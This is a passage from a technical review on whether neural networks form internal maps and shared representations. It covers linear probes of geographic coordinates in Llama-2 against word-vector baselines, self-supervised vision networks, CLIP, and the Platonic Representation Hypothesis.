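Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every list. The Pythia models, an openly available family with up to 6.9 billion weights in this study, did clearly worse than Meta's models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that the amount of training text explained the gap, since Pythia's developers used 300 billion tokens and Meta used 2 trillion.

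A non-linear probe barely improved on the linear one, scoring 0.926 rather than 0.911 for the largest model on the world list. A weighted sum is therefore enough to read out the coordinates, a result that a later theorem derives from the statistics of text. Adding a question about latitude and longitude before the name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens before it noticeably lowered the accuracy, so the information is stable across sensible prompts but not all inputs.

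### When country labels look like a map

A probe can produce a good map from a model that contains no map, as Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out. Suppose the vector for a place has one number for each country, equal to 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. If the French places in the data have an average latitude of 47, the probe can give France's number a weight of 47, and do the same for other countries with their own averages. It will then place both Paris and Marseille at 47 degrees north. The plot will look like a map with all the countries in the right positions, but the probe learned those positions from the researcher's coordinates and got only the country labels from the model.

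To test this possibility, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe repeatedly, each time leaving out every place in one country. They measured proximity error, which for a given place is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error averaged 0.071 when the probe was fitted on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it was not. Predictions for places in an omitted country were usually in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance.

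That result is better than chance, which rules out a model with only unrelated country labels, but labels for larger regions could still produce it. If Norway and Sweden share a "Scandinavia" feature, a probe fitted to Swedish places will put Norwegian ones nearby. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged this and called the test weak evidence.

They also checked whether a probe fitted without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, worked on that type. The proximity error for the largest model rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the different types of place largely share the same directions. Shared country labels could also explain why the error rose so little.

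### The same places without a language model

Barenholtz's baseline represents each place name by the average of its words' static embeddings, ignoring word order. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to these vectors, using the same training and test places. The comparison also includes the activations of Llama-2-7B and the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, and an artificial predictor that gives every place the average coordinates of its true country. The table covers the 6,690 test places whose names have a GloVe vector.

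| Source of the prediction | R squared, latitude | R squared, longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude | Correlation within countries, longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| word2vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of input embeddings | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
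| Average of the true country | 0.96 | 0.97 | none | none |

Averaged word vectors account for about half the variation in the coordinates. No network reads the name as a whole, so any information about location in the averages must come from how people use the separate words. The names themselves help a little, because about a quarter of the places on the world list came with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Both the language model and the word vectors therefore get part of the location from the input.

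The last row of the table is needed to interpret the others. It shows that differences between countries make up 96 per cent of the variation in latitude and 97 per cent of the variation in longitude. Assigning every place in a country the same point would therefore give an R squared above 0.88, so a score of 0.88 does not by itself show that a map is detailed.

Llama-2's lead over the word vectors is still real. Its vectors have 4,096 numbers against 300, but when Barenholtz reduced them to 300 principal components, R squared stayed at 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude. Most of the lead must come from what the layers compute, since averaging Llama-2's own input embeddings for the tokens of a name gives scores close to word2vec's. The model probably combines the parts of a name and identifies the place it refers to, which averaging separate words can't do.

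### Which words carry the signal

Barenholtz also looked for the words that make the coordinates readable. For each of 15,923 common words, excluding a list of country names, names of peoples and geographic terms, Barenholtz measured how similar the word's GloVe vector is to the name of every place, and how well these similarities track latitude or longitude. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", while names of western places are closer to the American universities "ucla", "purdue" and "baylor". Names of southern places are closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". Names of northern places are closer to words such as "theorem" and "xerox", which Barenholtz doesn't try to interpret.

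The strongest of these correlations is about 0.45, and none of the words is a coordinate. A probe can combine many such hints. British spelling does little to distinguish a town in India from one in Australia, but together with words about climate, language and institutions it narrows down the region.

A further test removed the directions that country names span from the GloVe vectors. R squared for latitude fell by 0.095, compared with an average of 0.032 for random sets of similar words. Removing the directions for words such as "north" and "east" lowered R squared no more than removing random ones. Most of the signal remained after every removal of this kind, so it must be spread over a large part of the vocabulary.

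### Order inside a country

To test whether a probe recovers more than the country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated what remained. This leaves nothing for a predictor that uses only the country. Llama-2's correlations, 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, are well above GloVe's but weak for a supposed map. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country raised R squared from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude, so by this measure the differences it predicted within countries added more error than information.

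Another of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to Gurnee and Tegmark. Nearly all the variation in location lies between countries, so an ordinary probe mainly learns to separate countries and may neglect position within them. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the rest. Overall R squared fell to 0.01 or less, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These results are compatible because only 4 per cent of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so explaining a third of that 4 per cent adds only about 0.01 to R squared.

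Also removing what static word vectors could predict beyond the country lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Static vectors therefore share some of the order within countries, but most of it remains without them. Barenholtz writes that every representation orders places poorly within countries. This is true of the original probe but understates what Llama-2's activations contain, which includes rough information about position within a country that averaged word vectors don't explain.

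The case for the language models is weaker for dates. The years of death span almost 2,800 years, and the century alone accounts for nearly all the variation. Llama-2's typical error was 95 years, compared with 175 for GloVe. Within a century, no representation in this comparison had a correlation above 0.12, and the refitted probe reached only 0.13 for Llama-2.

### Leaving out a continent

In an ordinary random split, almost every test place is in the same country as some of the training places. Barenholtz therefore fitted the probe to four continents, tested it on the fifth and repeated this for each of the five. Over all the held-out places, every representation in the study did worse than guessing the average. R squared was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2, and −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe.

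The size of the failure depends partly on how the test is designed. When the Americas are missing, the probe has few or no examples of far western longitudes, so it has to predict values outside the range it was fitted to. Its median longitude error in the Americas was 152 degrees with Llama-2 and 142 with GloVe, a large part of the total error. The other continents cover much of Asia's latitude range, and the median latitude error in Asia was 6.5 degrees with Llama-2 and 12 with GloVe.

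The result is evidence against a single flat coordinate system that covers the whole world and that a probe could extend to places it has never seen. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of map. If the vectors lie on a curved surface, like the Earth's, a straight-line rule fitted to one part may not work on another. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that the structure is a mesh, in which the model represents each place by its relation to nearby reference points, first coarse and then finer. A mesh would also make a probe fail on a continent left out of its training data, because the probe would have no coordinates for the reference points there.

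The language models generalised slightly on dates. When Barenholtz left out one period of history at a time, R squared was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but below 0 for both kinds of averaged word vector.

### Vectors for identified places

An average of word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name, such as the 31 US counties called Washington. A language model that sees only the name has a similar difficulty, but it can use the combination of words to narrow down the possibilities. To measure how much of Llama-2's lead comes from this, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. The vector is trained on the words around links to the article and on the other articles it shares links with. The next table covers the 5,984 test places that have such a vector.

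| Source of the prediction | R squared, latitude | R squared, longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, identified place | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 km |

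The static vectors for identified places match Pythia on R squared and come within about 0.1 of Llama-2. But Pythia's median error is 1,192 kilometres, about half that of the static vectors. R squared depends on squared errors, so a few very large misses can offset many good predictions. This is probably why Pythia's R squared is no better despite its lower median error.

The static vectors also have advantages that the language models don't. Someone has already matched each vector to the correct place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the list of places. Wikipedia's links probably help too, since an article about a town tends to link to its region and its neighbours. Barenholtz acknowledges the first two advantages and treats the vectors as an existence proof that fixed word associations can contain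 this much geographic information once the place is known. The vectors don't show how a language model arrives at its own result.

MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, an announcement from Barenholtz's laboratory, gives higher figures for static vectors, with an R squared of 0.71 to 0.87 for city coordinates and birth years. An earlier version of the study included a separate set of 272 cities, which Barenholtz removed in the revision. The figures from the 39,585 places are the ones to compare with Gurnee and Tegmark's.

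### What a successful probe proves

Both sides agree that text contains geographic information and that Llama-2 extracts more of it than averaged word vectors do, but they disagree about what the probe's accuracy shows. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether models learn superficial statistics or coherent representations of the world, and counted the map as evidence for coherent representations. Barenholtz's results show that this inference is premature, because word vectors, which clearly belong on the "statistics" side, pass a weaker version of the same test. An accurate probe would be strong evidence for a world map only if word associations could not produce similar accuracy.

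Barenholtz explicitly does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. The comparison can't fully determine whether the language models' advantage comes from richer word associations or from something different in kind. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, Barenholtz defends the much broader view that the meaning of words isn't grounded in the world at all. The probe results don't establish that view, and explaining them doesn't require it.

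A map assembled from thousands of hints in text may still be a map. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (2022) argues, in the context of human memory, that geographical maps don't strictly require spatial computation or a dedicated spatial memory. If so, finding coordinates in word vectors shows where a map can come from, but not whether the language model has one. It is then more useful to distinguish a list of region labels from an arrangement that also gets distances and directions right, both within regions and between distant ones. By that standard, Llama-2 has excellent region labels, some order inside countries, and no straight-line coordinate system that extends to unseen continents.

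A model may also contain a map without using it. To address this, Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for individual units, or neurons, whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. The activity of the best-matching neurons varied with the true location of cities, landmarks and other places. Because no one had fitted these neurons to coordinates, the result partly answers the worry that the researcher's probe supplies the geography.

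Gurnee and Tegmark then set one such neuron to zero in Llama-2-7B and looked for the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. In a sentence that described Mount Etna as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", the error for the next word, "Europe", rose by 1.97, which means the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its former value. Zeroing another neuron mostly worsened predictions of climate codes and temperatures. Both effects suggest that the model uses information about location. But zeroing a neuron that only marked places as European could have the first effect, and they listed only the ten worst passages for each neuron. Barenholtz's comparison does not examine the neurons, and other researchers have since tested more directly whether a model uses a map, for instance in a model trained on routes through Manhattan.

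Barenholtz proposes testing models on places whose names suggest the wrong location, which could better separate word associations from location. Dallas County in Iowa is a natural example, because "Dallas" is associated with Texas. If a model's vector for such a place moved to the right location and still ordered it correctly among its neighbours, averaged associations of the name would poorly explain the result.

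### Newer models

Llama-2-7B is a small model from 2023, and Barenholtz notes that larger ones may hold finer maps. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts language models for the coordinates of a described place, then probes their layers with a small non-linear network. The probe's estimates improve with depth and are most precise in the later layers, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's results levelled off around the middle. But the methods differ, and without a static baseline, the improvement could reflect either better country labels or a better map.

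Researchers can test commercial models by asking them questions, even when the models' activations aren't public. *GPSBench* (2026) tests how well 14 models match coordinates to places. GPT-5.1 was right for 81 per cent of countries, 61 per cent of provinces and 13 per cent of cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the group on all three, scored 97, 73 and 23 per cent. The decline is consistent with strong coarse knowledge and weak fine knowledge, but matching cities is also harder because there are far more of them than countries. Small random changes to the coordinates had little effect on the average scores, so the models probably don't rely on memorised strings of digits.

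For well-known places, however, a model may give accurate coordinates. In *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025), GPT-4o's estimates of the coordinates of a single landmark were typically wrong by about 270 metres. One landmark is too few to generalise from, and the model may have seen its coordinates in text. Still, the contrast with the probe's errors of hundreds of kilometres is a warning that a model can store a fact in a form that lets it write the answer, while a linear probe on the place's name finds only a rough position.

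### Longitude as a loop

Longitude runs around the Earth and returns to its starting point, while latitude ends at the poles. A straight axis for longitude therefore has to cut the loop somewhere. The usual numbering cuts it in the Pacific, where 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are neighbours even though the numbers differ by 358. A linear probe for longitude puts these neighbours near opposite ends of its scale.

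Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, examined whether models treat longitude as a loop. They used commercial models that return one vector for a whole text, and they needed no access to the models' layers. Their method resembles the offsets in word2vec. They chose a few pairs of places at opposite extremes, added up the differences between the vectors in each pair and used the sum as an axis. A place's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and this axis. With two pairs and a Google model, the scores for a set of famous places correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. The method placed the Statue of Liberty far from its true position, perhaps because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

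To test the loop, they divided well-known populated places into three arcs: Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They compared the scores in each arc with the order of the places from west to east and found correlations of 0.79, 0.70 and 0.93. The correlation was highest in the Pacific arc, which crosses the cut, where a model with ordinary numbered longitudes should do badly.

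This is what a loop would produce, but simpler arrangements would produce it too. Feuerstein and colleagues gave the model each city's country along with its name, as in "Manhattan, United States". The open Pacific also contains few large cities, so an axis that merely separated East Asia and Oceania from North America would put most places on that arc in roughly the right order. Good rankings along three separate arcs also don't show that the arcs join into a circle. For that, all the places would have to lie in the right order around a ring in a single plane. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest only that the model may represent longitude as a circle, and they are working on a circular projection to test this.

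## Links between images, and between images and words

Text about a city often mentions its country, language and climate, which a language model can use to work out where the city is. Photographs usually come without such clues, but networks trained only on images still learn to group pictures of similar things, and some develop units that respond to objects not labeled in their training data. Networks trained on images with captions also link a photograph to the place where it was taken. Since 2024, researchers have disputed whether separately trained image networks and language models come to arrange concepts in the same way.

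### Faces and outlines without labels

In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), Le and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled images. The usual method needed many labelled images, often with a box drawn around each face. They instead trained a network on random frames from YouTube videos. Some of its units came to respond to faces, and another became famous for responding to cats. Le and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had found only simple features because researchers had shrunk their data and networks to keep training times practical.

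Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO, which later studies often use as an example of a network trained without words. It involves two copies of the same network, a "student" and a "teacher". *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes the training, which works as follows:

1. The program cuts ten crops from one photograph and alters them in different ways. Two are large, covering at least 32 per cent of the picture, and eight are smaller.
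2. The teacher processes the two large crops, and the student processes all ten. For each crop, the network outputs a list of probabilities p over a set of entries that have no names or assigned meanings.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −Σ p_teacher log p_student, where the two lists come from different crops of the same photograph.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, by θ_teacher ← m θ_teacher + (1 − m) θ_student, with m just below 1.

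Suppose each output has only two entries, and the teacher's output for one crop of an image is (0.9, 0.1). If the student's output for another crop of the image is (0.5, 0.5), the error is 0.69. If the student also outputs (0.9, 0.1), the error falls to 0.33. To minimize the error, a student given a crop showing only a dog's ear therefore has to produce the same output as a teacher given a crop showing most of the dog.

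The two networks could also agree by giving the same output for every picture, much as Paccanaro and Hinton's vectors shrank to zero when nothing pushed them apart. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs, so that no single entry is the largest for every picture. A later version, DINOv2, also hides some patches of the student's image and trains the student to match the teacher's vectors for those patches.

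To measure how well categories separate, researchers fit a linear probe using labelled images. With DINO, the probe assigned 80.1 per cent of test images to the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the network had already arranged the images so that straight boundaries mostly separate the categories.

The representations also contain the outlines of objects. The network computes a vector for each small patch of the picture and a summary vector that draws more on some patches than on others. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review, reports how closely the most heavily used patches match the true outlines. The score is the area shared by the patches and the object, divided by the total area they cover, times 100. DINO scored 45.9, and a network of the same type trained with category labels scored 27.3. Training with a label like "dog" rewards any clue that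 identifies a dog, which may be why the network learns less about the dog's outline.

DINO is trained without labels, but its designers chose to train it to match crops of the same photograph. This training makes the network ignore differences in framing and keep what the crops have in common, which is often an object. This plausibly explains why the categories form, but it doesn't predict which ones will form or how they will be arranged relative to one another.

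### Object detectors inside scene classifiers

A scene classifier learns from photographs with one label for the whole picture, such as "kitchen", and none for the objects in it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to measure whether single units in such networks respond to particular objects or other visual concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a longer account with further experiments.

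The method uses pictures in which people have labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, the program finds the level of activity that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all image positions, and marks the regions above that level. It then compares these regions with the labelled regions for every concept, using the same kind of overlap score as for DINO's outlines:

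overlap = Σ (pixels in both regions) / Σ (pixels in either region)

The sums run over many images. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04, and it gets the label of the concept with the highest score. This is a lenient threshold. If the unit's regions and the labelled regions each cover 1,000 pixels, 80 shared pixels are enough, because 80/1,920 is 0.042. The best units score much higher. Among the units of a scene classifier, Bau and colleagues list one for trains with an overlap of 0.29 and one for dogs with 0.22. For regions of equal size, an overlap of 0.29 means that about 45 per cent of each is shared.

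Zhou and colleagues also compared the method with human judgement. People had described the units of AlexNet, an early image network that had been trained on scenes, and other people had checked the descriptions. The table shows how many units had descriptions that passed the check, grouped by the kind of thing described. It omits the smaller groups for materials, parts and whole scenes.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
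|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Raters who accepted the automatic label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

In the last layer, 114 of 256 units responded to objects, although the training labels named only scenes. The automatic labels are less reliable than human descriptions, which 91 per cent of raters accepted for that layer.

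Zhou and colleagues tested whether the object units were special, since any direction in a layer's space might match some concept if the layer contains information about many objects. They rotated the last layer's space at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent.

As with the four word vectors, the rotation loses no information. Researchers confirmed this by retraining the upper layers of a scene classifier on rotated and unrotated representations. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it. A network can therefore do its task about equally well with or without units that a person can name, so the need to classify scenes can't fully explain why such units form.

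The training task seems to influence which concepts appear. Networks trained on scenes developed more detectors than networks trained on single objects, probably because recognising a kitchen involves recognising several things in it. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had many texture detectors but almost no colour detectors, since its input has no colour. Object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Some units changed roles during training, such as one that responded to roads before it responded to cars.

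The need to recognise scenes helps explain why a network encodes objects, but it doesn't obviously explain why each object gets its own unit. Zhou and colleagues write that the reason such a representation appears is "not well understood". One clue is that adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activity in each layer, sharply reduced the number of detectors in their tests, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. They guess that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate the axes of its internal representations during training.

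Bau and colleagues found far fewer object detectors in the self-supervised networks of 2017 than in networks trained with labels. This finding is compatible with DINO's sharp outlines. The 2017 networks were mostly versions of AlexNet trained on tasks such as solving picture puzzles, and the detectors were single units, whereas DINO's outlines come from how it weights patches. How much a network seems to have learned about objects therefore depends a lot on how that learning is measured.

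### Matching pictures with captions

Unlike the networks discussed so far, CLIP connects pictures to words. Its developers trained it on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It consists of an image network and a text network, which output vectors of the same length. In training, CLIP is given N images and their N captions and has to pick out the N true pairs from all N × N combinations (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). With 1,000 images and their captions, 999,000 of the 1,000,000 combinations are false.

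Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The training error is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij/τ) ) + log( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ji/τ) ) ]

The first term is large if the image is too similar to other images' captions, and the second is large if the caption is too similar to other captions' images. The number τ controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. With two image-caption pairs and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.2 for all four combinations gives each true pair a probability of 0.5 and an error of 0.69. If the similarity rises to 0.3 for the true pairs and falls to 0.1 for the false ones, the probability rises to 0.88 and the error falls to 0.13.

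A photograph of the Eiffel Tower lies near the words "the Eiffel Tower in Paris" because the training rewards placing images near their captions. Links between photographs are less direct. The formula does not compare images with each other, but images with similar captions move towards similar text vectors and so towards each other. Word2vec brings words together in much the same way, through the neighbouring words they share.

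Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that single units in CLIP's image network also form such links. Some units respond to a particular region of the world, whether the picture shows the written name of a country there, the country's position on a map or a scene typical of it. These pictures look very different, but people caption them with similar words.

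### Where a photograph was taken

If captions supply links to places, networks trained with captions should encode location better than networks trained on images alone. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) tested this on photographs, using the kind of linear probe that Gurnee and Tegmark used on place names. They sorted Flickr pictures into 40 groups, such as streets, food and signs, and added a collection of landmarks. They took 5,000 pictures from each source, with at most five from any one small region.

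Location was easiest to read from pictures of streets, buildings and landmarks, and hardest from close-ups of objects. Networks trained with text reached an R squared of about 0.8 on the best groups of images, while most image-only networks averaged below 0.3. Pictures of signs and writing gave usable information about location only in the networks trained with text.

These networks differ in many ways besides whether they were trained on text, including which images they learned from. The stricter comparison uses networks trained on images from the same collection, some with captions and some without. The table gives the results for landmarks.

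| Training task | Weights | R squared |
|---|---|---|
| Match images with captions (MetaCLIP) | 87 million | 0.53 |
| | 300 million | 0.70 |
| | 600 million | 0.73 |
| Match crops and hidden patches (DINOv2 method) | 300 million | 0.26 |
| | 1 billion | 0.39 |
| | 7 billion | 0.56 |
| Fill in hidden patches (masked autoencoder) | 300 million | 0.11 |
| | 1 billion | 0.14 |

In networks with 300 million weights, captions raise R squared from 0.26 to 0.70. Part of that gap may come from longer training, since Locatelli and colleagues list 12.8 billion steps for the caption networks and 2 billion for most of the others. The largest image-only network weakens this explanation, because it trained for 8 billion steps and has more than 20 times as many weights as the middle caption network, yet scored lower, at 0.56. That score also shows that images alone carry a good deal of information about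 place. Non-linear probes didn't close the gap between the caption and image-only networks.

To check whether CLIP-like networks had memorised pictures whose captions named the country, Locatelli and colleagues removed test pictures with captions that mentioned countries or coordinates. The results barely changed, so memorised test pictures are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The networks could still have learned what France looks like from other captions that named France, which is probably how text helps.

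As with the text probes, estimated locations can be far off even when R squared is high. For a large CLIP network, the median error on landmarks was 828 kilometres in Europe and 8,152 kilometres in South America. About two thirds of the landmark pictures come from Europe. The advantage over image-only networks also shrank when Locatelli and colleagues trained the networks further to name a landmark's country from 51 options. CLIP reached 36 per cent, and a DINOv2 network of similar size reached 29 per cent.

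They also tried to change the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that describes pictures in words. They took the numbers that mattered most to the probe in the model's internal vector for one landmark and replaced them with the corresponding numbers for another. In one case, the model then placed an Egyptian pyramid in Rome. Across 208 pairs of landmarks, the swap changed the location but not the landmark's name in at most 11 per cent of cases. That count misses answers with small spelling errors, but the result is weak evidence that the model keeps location in a separate part of the vector that can be moved from one landmark to another.

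It is less clear what the image-only networks respond to. In *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) covered parts of the street photographs given to a classifier that tells France, India and Japan apart. Its accuracy depended heavily on regions that included vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings. The classifier learned from country labels, so the results show which visual clues to location exist, but not whether an image-only network would learn them.

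### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

CLIP's two networks produce matching representations because they are trained to. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the bolder claim that networks trained separately, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on the same representation. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In their version, pictures and text are both shadows of the same world, and better networks recover more of it.

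The vectors of two separate networks can't be compared directly, since even their lengths may differ. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items are neighbours. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to an image network and the captions to a language model, and found each item's k nearest neighbours within its own network. The alignment score is

alignment = average over items i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

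Here N_image(i) is the k pictures nearest to picture i, and N_text(i) is the k captions nearest to caption i. With k = 10, a score of 0.2 means that, on average, two of the ten pictures nearest to a given picture have captions that are also among the ten nearest to its caption. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give a score of about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks. Those that did well on a broad set of visual tasks gave images similar neighbours, while weak ones differed from the strong ones and from each other. Alignment between image networks and language models rose steadily as the language models got better at predicting text, and was also higher for better image networks. CLIP's image networks had the highest alignment, as expected, but lost some of it after further training on ImageNet categories.

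Huh and colleagues argue that training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ, because fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for one. Larger networks can also represent more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be among them. If only one representation suits all tasks, large networks trained on all of them should find it. This argument assumes that good performance limits which representations a network can have, but experiments on small networks show that it need not. Huh and colleagues also note that touch can convey a shape but not its colour, so different senses may never lead to identical representations.

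### Translating between networks without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, proposed a stronger form of the hypothesis for text. If two networks arrange texts in nearly the same way, it should be possible to translate one network's vectors into the other's without having vectors for any text from both. They used models that turn a passage of text into one vector. They trained each translator on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages.

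The translator maps both sets of vectors into a shared space and out again. In one part of the training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. This could succeed even if every text ended up in the wrong place, as long as the overall distribution of vectors looked right. Jha and colleagues therefore also penalised the translator when a vector translated to the other space and back didn't return to its starting point, and when translation changed the similarities between texts.

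In the test, the translator had to match each translated vector to the right one of 8,192 candidates. The table shows four of the twenty translation directions tested. Translators trained on questions and Wikipedia passages did very well on similar texts, but some did poorly on medical records.

| From | To | Correct with no translation | Correct on similar texts | Correct on tweets | Correct on medical records |
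|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite | GTE | 0% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR | E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE | Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is not evidence of convergence, because GTE and Stella both started from the same kind of older language model and their vectors matched before any translation. The other rows are stronger evidence, since those models have different origins and no shared coordinates. For these pairs of models, methods that directly match two sets of points found almost none of the correct matches, even when those matches were among the candidates.

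The medical results show that the shared arrangement is less universal than the paper's title suggests. Average cosine similarity does not reflect this. Medical records translated from GTR to E5 had an average similarity of 0.82 to their targets, nearly the same as for ordinary text, but only 1 per cent were closest to the right target. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. All these models learned from text, so it is unclear whether an image network would have the same arrangement.

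Two arrangements can be impossible to match even when they are identical. In the example of four words on a plane, Paris, France, Rome and Italy form a rectangle. Without names, the rectangle looks the same as its mirror image, so no method could tell the French pair from the Italian one. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the general point that matching without pairs requires each space to be irregular enough for its points to be told apart. A failed translation is therefore weak evidence against a shared arrangement, although success is good evidence for one.

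### How much of the agreement comes from the measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some popular measures rise with network size even when there is nothing to agree on. One cause is the length of the vectors. If two sets of n random vectors are unrelated, with d₁ and d₂ independent numbers per vector, the sum of the squared covariances between them still averages

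d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

Longer vectors thus produce more accidental agreement. The other cause is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by chance.

The correction shuffles the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, then repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. This is done many times. The score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero, τ. For a raw score s, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. If τ = 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

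They applied the correction to 204 pairs, each made up of an image network and a language model. The correlation between alignment and the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when alignment was measured with linear CKA, which is based on the similarities among all items at once, but stayed near 0.85 with the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in the overall shape of the space or even in the distances between neighbours. They say this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

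*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tests neighbours and distances separately, at local and global scales.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the agreement is local. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 per cent of the total. If the collection contains only a few cars, each car will have the others as neighbours in both networks, so the score is weak evidence of agreement on finer distinctions. With millions of pictures, a car's nearest neighbours in an image network might be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model might be captions about the same model of car.

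Researchers kept the same 1,024 test items but looked for their neighbours in a growing collection of pictures and captions. When the collection reached 15 million, the alignment between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA had fallen from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. These scores are still well above the level expected by chance, which also falls as the collection grows.

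Some decline is expected, because finding the same ten neighbours among millions is harder. By comparison, pairs of language models and pairs of image networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Alignment between pictures and text remained stable when the number of neighbours was always 1 per cent of the collection. So image networks and language models agree on broad groups, but largely disagree on which items are closest.

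Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend with model quality had continued, using 55 language models, many of them released after the original study. When quality was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning, the old trend line predicted the alignment of the stronger new models worse than their average did, with R squared between −1.75 and −0.58. The original trend concerned how well models predict text, and it partly held for two measures closer to that, with R squared of 0.30 and 0.49.

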